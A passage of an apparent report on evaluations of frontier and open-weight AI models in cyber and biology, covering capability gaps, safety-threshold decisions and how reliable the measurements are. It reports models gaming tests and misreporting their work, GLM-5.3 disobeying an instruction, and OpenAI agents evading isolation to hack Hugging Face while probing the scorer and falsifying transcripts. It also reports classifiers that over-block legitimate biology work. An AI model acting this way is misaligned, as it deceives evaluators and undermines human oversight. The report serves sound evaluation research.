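Other testers get different figures, partly because they measure different things. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability but to GPT-5.2, an older model, in overall ability. In May, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across five fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

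| Tester | Open model | What the tests covered | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

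It is less certain that the gap has narrowed. AISI's 2025 figure comes from internal tests, and the old and new ranges overlap between 6 and 7 months. Epoch AI's later estimate falls within that overlap.

A gap that is shorter in months can also be wider in ability if progress has sped up. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete fell from eight months to 4.7 months. At the slower rate, the leader can complete tasks twice as long as a model eight months behind can, while at the faster rate, it can complete tasks 2^(5.5/4.7), or about 2.25, times as long as a model five and a half months behind can. This rough calculation uses the middle of each of AISI's ranges.

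AISI cares about the gap because it gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download a model with abilities similar to today's best. But its estimate is based on past models, and AISI warned that it did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large advances that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. As of July, no open model that AISI had tested matched either one.

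AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to adapt its prompts and tools to them. A small underestimate seems plausible for cyber, since OpenAI's extra training of gpt-oss in that field had also made little difference.

Equal token limits may also favour closed models. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help with a step that DeepSeek occasionally gets right, but not with one it can never do. AISI used other providers for the open models, so its costs may have differed.

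### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, made Kimi K3 available on July 16, 2026 and planned to release the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on July 23. Until the weights are released, only the developer and its chosen hosts have them, so a serious finding can still lead the developer to keep them private. Moonshot's schedule gave outsiders at most 11 days to test the model before that point. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk might have offered another check, but The Next Web reports that they have not so far covered open models.

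On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. TechInformed points out that later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. Kimi K3 had therefore probably done less than half the work by step 17. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven.

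On ExploitBench, the benchmark of browser flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026). Kimi K3 did not produce a complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws, but if they are typical of similar flaws, its true rate of complete exploits could still be as high as about 7%.

The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the leading models. Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps on the same network, so by AISI's method Kimi K3 was about five months behind on that test. The gap looks larger when measured in steps because the closed models had improved so much since February.

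The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, so the model's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. Relying on one benchmark can also mislead in a way that a margin of error may not capture. In CAISI's tests for its GLM-5.2 report, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench to Mythos Preview's 57.2%, but it led by 70.5% to 65.6% on a set of security puzzles. Kimi K3 could likewise be better or worse at other skills than its rating suggests.

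A model's score on a benchmark depends on how the test is set up. CAISI's own July 8 report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, three points lower than the joint assessment did two weeks later. The standard error was only 0.9 points, so a change in the set-up is a more likely explanation than chance. CAISI had rebuilt the benchmark in its own testing software and limited each attempt to 300 messages. A gap of a few points between two models' scores from different publications is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

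UK AISI and CAISI updated their page on August 12 but still described the results as preliminary. Fuller results exist for two later open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Tests of the weights themselves

Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on August 14 Z.ai warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Z.ai evaluated the model with vetted security partners during the delay and published scores on two cyber benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It released the weights on August 25 (noze's *GLM-5.3*), three days early.

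How the model compares with others depends on the benchmark. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports a score of 84.5 on CyberGym, the highest in the table. On ExploitBench the model scores 54.4, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4 but over 20 points below the two best models listed. Z.ai deserves some credit for publishing both scores, since either one alone could have given a misleading picture of whether the model leads the field or is well behind.

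On September 17, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that open models are risky. The two government institutes don't have that interest, and their findings make Anthropic's account of the model's ability more credible.

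Irregular tested the official weights on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Among closed models, Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3's weights. Three successes are too few to measure the gap between open and closed models precisely.

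Irregular also found a problem with tests of whether a model can discover flaws. Its testers had inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model used its memory of the original code. A model that remembers the original can notice what has changed, which is much easier than discovering a flaw in unfamiliar code. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the model learned the code in training. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem inflates scores for both open-weight and closed models, though not necessarily by the same amount.

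Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi was the first open model to match Mythos 5, Anthropic's leading model in June, on three new simulated networks. The gap between the two models was therefore about four months to Kimi's first release and five to the release of its weights. The five-month gap matters more for misuse, because Moonshot could still cut users off until it released the weights.

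*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one of the networks in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. With so few successes, either model could be much better than the other. Neither solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network. As in AISI's earlier tests, no human defenders were trying to stop the models. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42.

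AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held" since July. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed ones in 2027. GPT-6 Astra came out in September and later solved Zero Energy. If the gap stays between 4 and 7 months, an equally capable open model would arrive between January and April.

Across these outside tests, the open models' built-in safeguards generally did little to get in the testers' way.

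### Biology and chemistry

Outside testers have published much less about open models' abilities in biology and chemistry. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks and on biology tasks that could serve good or harmful purposes. It placed the model a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields, according to The Next Web. The cyber comparison with Opus 4.7 is incomplete because Opus refused too many requests for SaferAI to finish the benchmark. Testers who have only the public version of a closed model can easily underestimate it, which makes the open model seem closer than it is. AISI and CAISI avoid much of this problem because developers give them versions with the outer safeguards switched off.

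CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and graded whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but didn't check accuracy, so a wrong answer would score as highly as an equally detailed correct one. This is a reasonable way to test safeguards, but it can't show how much a model would help someone make a weapon.

CAISI's ordinary science tests offer indirect evidence about CBRN risk. On a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 (90.9%) and a little below GPT-5.5 (95.5%). On harder problems in the same subjects, it scored 74.5%, compared with 79% to 83% for three closed models. GLM-5.2 seems closer to the leaders in scientific knowledge than in exploiting software flaws, where it scored about half as high as Opus 4.8. However, leading models already score close to the maximum on the first test,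 and neither test covers practical laboratory work.

None of these assessments included a trial with novices, and AISI warns against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other fields. A developer that wants to argue its open model adds no biological risk beyond that of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore has little public evidence about how much help those models give.

### What companies can learn from the results

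Outside tests are useful to a company choosing an open model because developers' own results can make their models look better than they are. Based on DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro appeared to be about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had fixed its tests before seeing any results, put the gap at eight months. Opus 4.6 was one of the models that V4 Pro appeared to match in DeepSeek's figures, but on CAISI's combined scale Opus scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. This means Opus had about three times the odds of solving a given task.

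A company that hosts a model may not be running the exact version that outsiders tested. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran a compressed copy on its own servers, because Z.ai appeared to offer that version to its customers. It first reproduced some of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. CAISI warns that results may differ on other services, especially in tests of safeguards. A host can check its own setup by reproducing published scores in the same way.

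A host also takes over some of the duties that the developer of a closed model would have. It can monitor its customers and add filters, though these filters protect only its own service. Suppliers are starting to sell or give away tools for both. Mistral, for instance, has released a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language.

A company that fine-tunes a model has to be more careful, because published test results are for the original weights. A biology start-up like the one in METR's example would need to repeat the relevant tests after retraining a model, particularly if it planned to publish the new weights.

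For a company that uses an open model, the more immediate danger may be what the model does inside the company's systems. In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably a model obeys restrictions before giving it wider access, and to monitor its reasoning and actions as well as its results. CAISI also tests whether outsiders can trick a model into working for them, for example through instructions hidden in an email. GLM-5.2 resisted this better than the other open models CAISI tested, but less well than the US closed models.

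Public guidance gives companies that use open-weight models few specific tests to run. NIST AI 800-4, a document from the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, collects current practices and common difficulties in monitoring AI systems after deployment. CAISI has also agreed to support the evaluation of AI products that the federal government is considering buying. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre encourages organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI. This is sensible advice for anyone who might be attacked with an open model, even if they don't use one.

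Few companies have published their own tests, and those that have tend to sell security products or advice. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, tested GLM-5.2 soon after its release and found it about as good as leading US models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives more mixed results. Semgrep measured how well systems detect one common type of flaw, using a score that rewards finding real flaws and penalises false alarms. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, and Semgrep's own product scored between 53% and 61%. In Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems, while Claude Opus with Graphistry's software solved 35.

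Both companies benefit from showing that their software improves results, but the finding is plausible because better tools usually bring out more of a model's ability. The consultancy Booz Allen, which tested US and Chinese models for *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), likewise argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", though it too sells cyber defence. A company that adds its own tools to an open model should therefore treat published scores for the bare model as a minimum.

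Hugging Face also used one of these models, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't change its defences that fast. Published tests don't settle the disagreement, because they measure how well a model attacks or finds flaws, not how quickly organisations fix those flaws.

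## Threshold decisions for API models and what was seen afterwards

A developer can loosen an API model's safeguards later, so it can act on weaker evidence than a developer about to publish a model's weights. Anthropic and OpenAI made five notable decisions about API models between May 2025 and September 2026.

| Model | What the company concluded | What changed at release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | CBRN: not determined | Stricter filters and security |
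| ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | Biology and chemistry: treated as High without definitive evidence | The safeguards required for High |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Cyber: a large advance, but no threshold to cross | Selected partners only |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Treated as past the lower chemical and biological threshold; no cyber threshold | Extra safeguards for the public, fewer for approved users |
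| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Cyber: Critical | Stronger safeguards, with advanced cyber work limited to selected users |

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

Claude Opus 4's uplift in Anthropic's planning trial was just within the range the company considered acceptable. Anthropic later said it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific education. When it released the model, Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model needed the stricter protections it was getting.

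Anthropic presented this as erring on the side of caution. But its policy at the time required those protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model it had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold, even if it had not confirmed the danger.

Anthropic added classifiers that screen questions and answers for help with CBRN weapons. They target long sequences of advice that could help someone complete a whole project, so a single publicly available fact may still get through. To protect the model weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started this work early, although it had judged that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these protections. Without that preparation, a late doubt about Opus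 4 would probably have forced Anthropic to either delay the model or release it with too little protection.

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks for its user. It was the company's first product rated High for biology, although the *ChatGPT agent system card* says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

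*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, found that the agent performed much like earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. The agent's higher rating therefore probably had more to do with how OpenAI weighed the results than with the results themselves. The rating also changed OpenAI's argument for safety, which for the first time relied on safeguards rather than on the claim that its models lacked dangerous abilities.

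*Risky Business*, an assessment by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, presented the decision as an example for other developers. Fortune (2025), however, treated the precaution as a finding, reporting that the rating meant the model could give novices meaningful help. The High threshold describes that capability, but OpenAI had said it could not confirm that the model had it.

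### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview was the most restrictive of the five. The company offered the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work. Anthropic stated in the system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no cyber threshold. It monitored these partners but did not block the requests its classifiers flagged, because blocking would have hindered their defensive work.

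Anthropic relied more on the model's work with real software than on its benchmark scores. With little human guidance, the model found unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and turned many of them into working exploits. Anthropic also ran 35 tasks from Cybench, an older set of security puzzles, and the model solved all of them on every attempt.

An experiment with the Firefox browser shows that the skill that had changed most was exploiting flaws. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in Firefox but exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview started from the same flaws and exploited them very reliably. However, the test left out some of the browser's normal defences, and nearly every success used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview did less well but still beat the older models. The system card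 gives the size of the drop only in a chart.

Commenters discussing *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether the policy had failed by not governing this release. One suggested that Anthropic limited the release because it had seen a specific threat, different from those the policy addresses. Both views have some merit. Anthropic did hold the model back, but the policy gave no way to predict that decision and gives none to predict the next one.

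For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic applied strong safeguards without settling whether the model had crossed the lower threshold. It judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers new weapons. In its trial on catastrophic biological scenarios, people with biology PhDs wrote scenarios with the model, all of which had critical shortcomings, while experts consistently produced largely feasible ones.

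That verdict also depended on how Anthropic interpreted its own threshold, which it settled while making the decision. The threshold then in force applied to models that could "significantly help" a capable group. Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, this already covered Mythos Preview and many other models because they made people more productive. It took the threshold to mean a much larger change, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the text. The current wording, about replacing a leading specialist, is much clearer.

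### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released a model of the same class in two versions, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for approved users. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model answers instead. Partners in the restricted cyber programme got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic planned a separate programme for a small number of biologists.

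Anthropic now accepted that the model's abilities were dangerous, so its case for release depended on the safeguards. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks. This is weak evidence about determined attackers, because nobody tried to get around the safeguards in those tests. In more relevant testing, outsiders invited by Anthropic spent over 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, though AISI made some progress towards one in a brief test.

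Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. This is a drawback for business customers who would prefer that the company kept none of their traffic.

A government can still restrict a model after its developer has decided to release it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Fable and Mythos within days of their launch. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone, and they returned after the government lifted the controls on June 30.

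### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's finding on GPT-6 Astra was the most definite of the five. The company was unsure in August 2026, but by September 1 it had given the model a firm Critical rating for cyber.

A model can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. But the evidence in OpenAI's announcement mainly concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many critical systems. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both. It also found and exploited two unknown flaws during a benchmark meant to test known ones.

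One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so outsiders have to take part of the finding on trust. AISI's December result on the simulated network Zero Energy is better evidence that Astra can attack a hardened target when given a general goal, but it came three months after OpenAI's decision.

OpenAI had already paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. Before release, the company also trained the model to resist attempts to get forbidden cyber help. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work and planned to admit more defenders later.

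Everyone else got a more restricted version on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The public could use it two days after OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the company's highest cyber threshold. Anthropic, by contrast, had withheld a less capable model that had crossed no cyber threshold. The companies decided differently largely because of how much each trusted its safeguards at the time.

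### Acting before the evidence is clear

A developer that can't rule out danger can weigh the cost of safeguards against the harm they might prevent. Let p be the probability that the model is past the threshold, L the expected loss that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having if

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

If the loss is 20 times the cost of precautions (C), the developer should take them once the probability that the model is dangerous passes 5%, even if it still believes the model is probably safe. C is usually much higher for an open-weight model, because withholding the weights may be the only reliable precaution.

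Even for an API model, safeguards can heavily burden a few users. Fable 5's safeguards came on in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. In August it retrained the classifier and cut these interruptions by about 85%, which mainly helped people with everyday health or educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic defends its decision by arguing that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

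Most of the conversations such a classifier blocks will be harmless, because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose that 10 in a million biology conversations are dangerous, and that a classifier catches all 10 but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It then blocks about 50,000 harmless conversations, or 5,000 for each dangerous one. Cutting the false alarms by 85% would still leave 750 harmless conversations blocked for each dangerous one.

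OpenAI warned that its monitoring might interrupt Astra users' legitimate work, including long-running tasks and some tasks with no obvious connection to security. A person using ChatGPT could review the action and continue, but a task running through the API would stop.

### Does precaution let companies avoid an answer?

A company that acts whenever it can't rule out danger may never have to say what would count as crossing the threshold. OpenAI released GPT-5 the month after ChatGPT Agent and repeated, almost word for word, its statement that it lacked definitive evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 was past the lower chemical and biological threshold, and eleven months later it still found it "hard to be confident" about a far more capable model. Anthropic explained that it might analyse such questions in less detail once it had the necessary safeguards,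 because the answer then mattered less to its overall assessment of risk.

This is reasonable as long as the safeguards are good enough whichever answer is right. A company gains little from spending months on a trial that won't change what it does. But without an answer, it can't tell when it can safely remove the safeguards, a possibility Anthropic had raised for Opus 4. Other developers, including those deciding whether to publish weights, can't use the model as a reference point either.

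The next level can also be vague. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When the company applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, its policy still had no public definition of ASL-4, yet Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards. Even under that definition, outsiders could not see what protections Anthropic would need for a more dangerous model.

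Anthropic's later findings have been more definite. In August 2026 it wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift in biology. It also found that a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, does not reach Anthropic's higher chemical and biological thresholds. Neither finding shows how much Opus 4 could have helped a novice in 2025.

A developer could answer the objection by publishing its estimate of the probability that a model is past the threshold, along with the kind of result that would raise or lower that estimate. "We cannot rule it out" could mean a probability of 2% or 60%, and those figures might justify very different safeguards.

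### What real use shows in biology

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biology cases, three involving viruses and two involving toxins. Anthropic knew of no other company that had published such evidence about its own platform. The users were working scientists, several connected with state-supported research, who had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions. Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm, and the same kinds of research can lead to vaccines and medicines.

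Claude's help varied a great deal. In one case, Anthropic's classifiers blocked scientists' requests, and the service they were using later sent such requests to other companies' models. In another, the classifiers limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which provided mostly clerical help. A third user used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour.

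The two toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons rather than to stop experts from studying new compounds. Anthropic concluded that filters alone can't separate good from bad uses of such research, and that it should offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

These cases are better evidence about the safeguards than about the earlier ratings, because the lower thresholds that worried Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 concern people with little training, and these scientists are experts. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that experts in state-linked programmes want its models enough to evade its restrictions, but not as evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat.

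### What real use shows in cyber

Harm from cyber misuse is easier to observe. In the same account, Anthropic describes criminals who broke into a software supplier and took data from about 200 of its customers. In another case, attackers went from first access to stealing large amounts of data within hours. All the cyber cases involved models below the Fable and Mythos class, so criminals didn't need the most capable models to do serious damage.

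Anthropic assesses uplift in these cases by the speed, scale and depth of an attack. It has no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same criminals would have achieved without AI or with another company's model.

Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence for Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. This fits the Firefox experiment, where the older model had already found the flaws and the newer one was much better at exploiting them.

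A seven-month lead also limits how long a restriction can help. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* expected many competitors to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about five months after Mythos Preview. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public could therefore give defenders only a little time to fix their software.

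### Why misuse reports can't settle a rating

A capability rating describes a model without safeguards, but almost all users use it with safeguards on. If a highly rated model leads to no known harm, its developer may have overestimated the danger, or the safeguards may have worked. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which is consistent with both explanations. The classifiers limited the researcher to weaker models, so that case can't show how much a stronger model would have helped.

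Companies also miss some misuse. If a company had a 20% chance of detecting each serious case, independently of the others, it would have about a 33% chance of missing five out of five (0.8⁵). The missed cases are probably not a random sample, because skilled people are better at making dangerous work look ordinary. Banning an account may not end the activity. One operator in Anthropic's biology cases returned within days.

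Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for violations of all kinds, and chose its published case studies because they were notable or new. The case studies therefore can't show how common biological misuse is. A separate search of 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that Anthropic considers adversarial found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

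Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in how readers interpret these cases, because the cases support its arguments for vetted access and against use of its models in certain countries. It withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents, partly to protect the scientists. That is a good reason, but without those details outsiders cannot check whether the company judged the cases fairly.

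A biological rating could probably be clearly confirmed only if a novice came close to making a weapon with a model's help. Even then, investigators would have to work out whether that person could have got as far without it. A lack of such cases is only weak evidence against the rating, because few people attempt biological attacks. Cyber attacks are common enough for companies to learn from them much sooner, but companies would still need to know what the attackers could have done with other tools.

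## How reliable the measurements are

Misuse after a release rarely shows whether a capability rating was correct, so the rating's reliability depends on the tests behind it. A developer may release a dangerous model with too few safeguards if the tests understate its ability, or restrict a model that would have done little harm if they overstate it.

### Scores that are too low

Refusals can push a score almost to zero, as they did for the released version of gpt-oss-120b, and testers don't all count them the same way. For their study of novices, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI and SecureBio also ran four models on their own on a long-form virology test, ten times each, and scored every refusal as zero. SecureBio later left refusals out of its scores for GPT-6.2 Astra.

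The models Zhang and colleagues tested had other disadvantages. On the virology test, the human participants received the key scientific paper, but the models had to find it themselves. On the multiple-choice tests, the models got each question without any example answers, whereas novices with AI could question several models at length. The models often beat the people using them despite these disadvantages, and better elicitation would probably have raised their scores further.

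The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the same ability with several differently worded questions, because a model may fail on one wording and not another. Small computing budgets also lead tests to underestimate ability, as AISI found when it raised its token limits.

Outside testers may also receive a weaker model than the one customers get. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that AISI found a substantial gap between the early Claude Mythos Preview it first tested and the final version. On The Last Ones, the early version succeeded in three of ten runs and the final version in six. This is weak evidence of a gap, since two equally able models would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. It is more convincing that the final version succeeded on an industrial network where the early one had failed.

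### Scores that are too high

Leaked questions can raise the scores of both people and models. Zhang and colleagues stopped one test early, and their participants also found a few questions online from another, LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions. The researchers continued that test and asked participants not to look at the answers, but such a request can't help when a model has already been trained on them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends decontamination, which generally means removing test questions from the training data, but outside testers can't do this for a developer's model.

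It is hard to say how much leaks inflate scores. They may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on recent browser flaws, but those flaws may also be harder. Simplified test settings are another source of error, because a model that takes over a simulated network without defenders may fail against an alert security team.

A model can also pass a test without showing the skill the test is meant to measure. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model the institute checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests without being prompted to. More capable models did not cheat more often. The institute thinks the way developers train a model has a large influence on cheating.

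Asking a model about its behaviour is a poor way to detect cheating. When testers asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. The institute used another AI system to look for cheating, but that system may have missed some cases, so the counts are minimums.

UK AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results. Manual review is a useful safeguard, but reviewers can miss cheating, and testers often lack time for the review just before a release. At worst, cheating can invalidate a test, and UK AISI notes that it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

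### Agents that investigated the scoring

In one example from July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, with tens of thousands of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers.

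Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without completing the tasks. They held back because they thought the scorer would also check how they got the answers. METR understands that OpenAI had no such check, so the answers would have counted as successes.

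If the agents had submitted those answers, the test would have overstated their ability to exploit the assigned flaws. Passes on solvable tasks would have looked like skill, although any pass on an impossible task would have exposed the cheating. The agents could also have scored too low on solvable tasks if they spent their time investigating the scorer instead of solving them. The incident is evidence of considerable hacking ability, but not of the specific ability that ExploitGym measures.

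The usual margin of error assumes that runs are independent, which they aren't when agents communicate with each other. If one agent discovers a shortcut and 50 others copy it, all 51 passes come from one discovery, and the calculated margin will be much too narrow.

Reading the transcripts may not fully solve these problems. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse its roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and warned that these agents were often unreliable.

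### Repeating a measurement

A model can give different answers to the same question, so testers often run a test several times. Repeated runs reduce the error from this variation, but not the error from using a limited set of questions. Suppose a model scores 50% on 100 questions, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. If it has a 50% chance of getting each question right on every run, running the test ten times narrows the margin to about three points. If it always gets the same 50 questions right, the extra runs don't narrow the margin, because they give no new information about how it would do on other questions. A developer that reports only the variation between runs can therefore make a small test look more precise than it is.

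Human graders add another source of variation, as the gap between Amazon's technical and operational specialists showed. Even a high rate of agreement can be misleading when most plans fail. If two graders each pass 10% of plans at random, they will agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

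If the two graders agreed on 91% of the plans, kappa would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

People checking an automated grader can make mistakes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a researcher describes reading runs that a grader had flagged as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2. The model's account of its work was so convincing that the grader seemed wrong, but closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed its own solution.

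It is rare for two organisations to publish results for the same model on nearly the same test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives one example, comparing OpenAI's and SecureBio's results for two models on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI used questions with a single correct answer, while SecureBio asked the models to identify every correct statement.

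| Model | OpenAI's score (single answer) | SecureBio's score (all correct statements) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |

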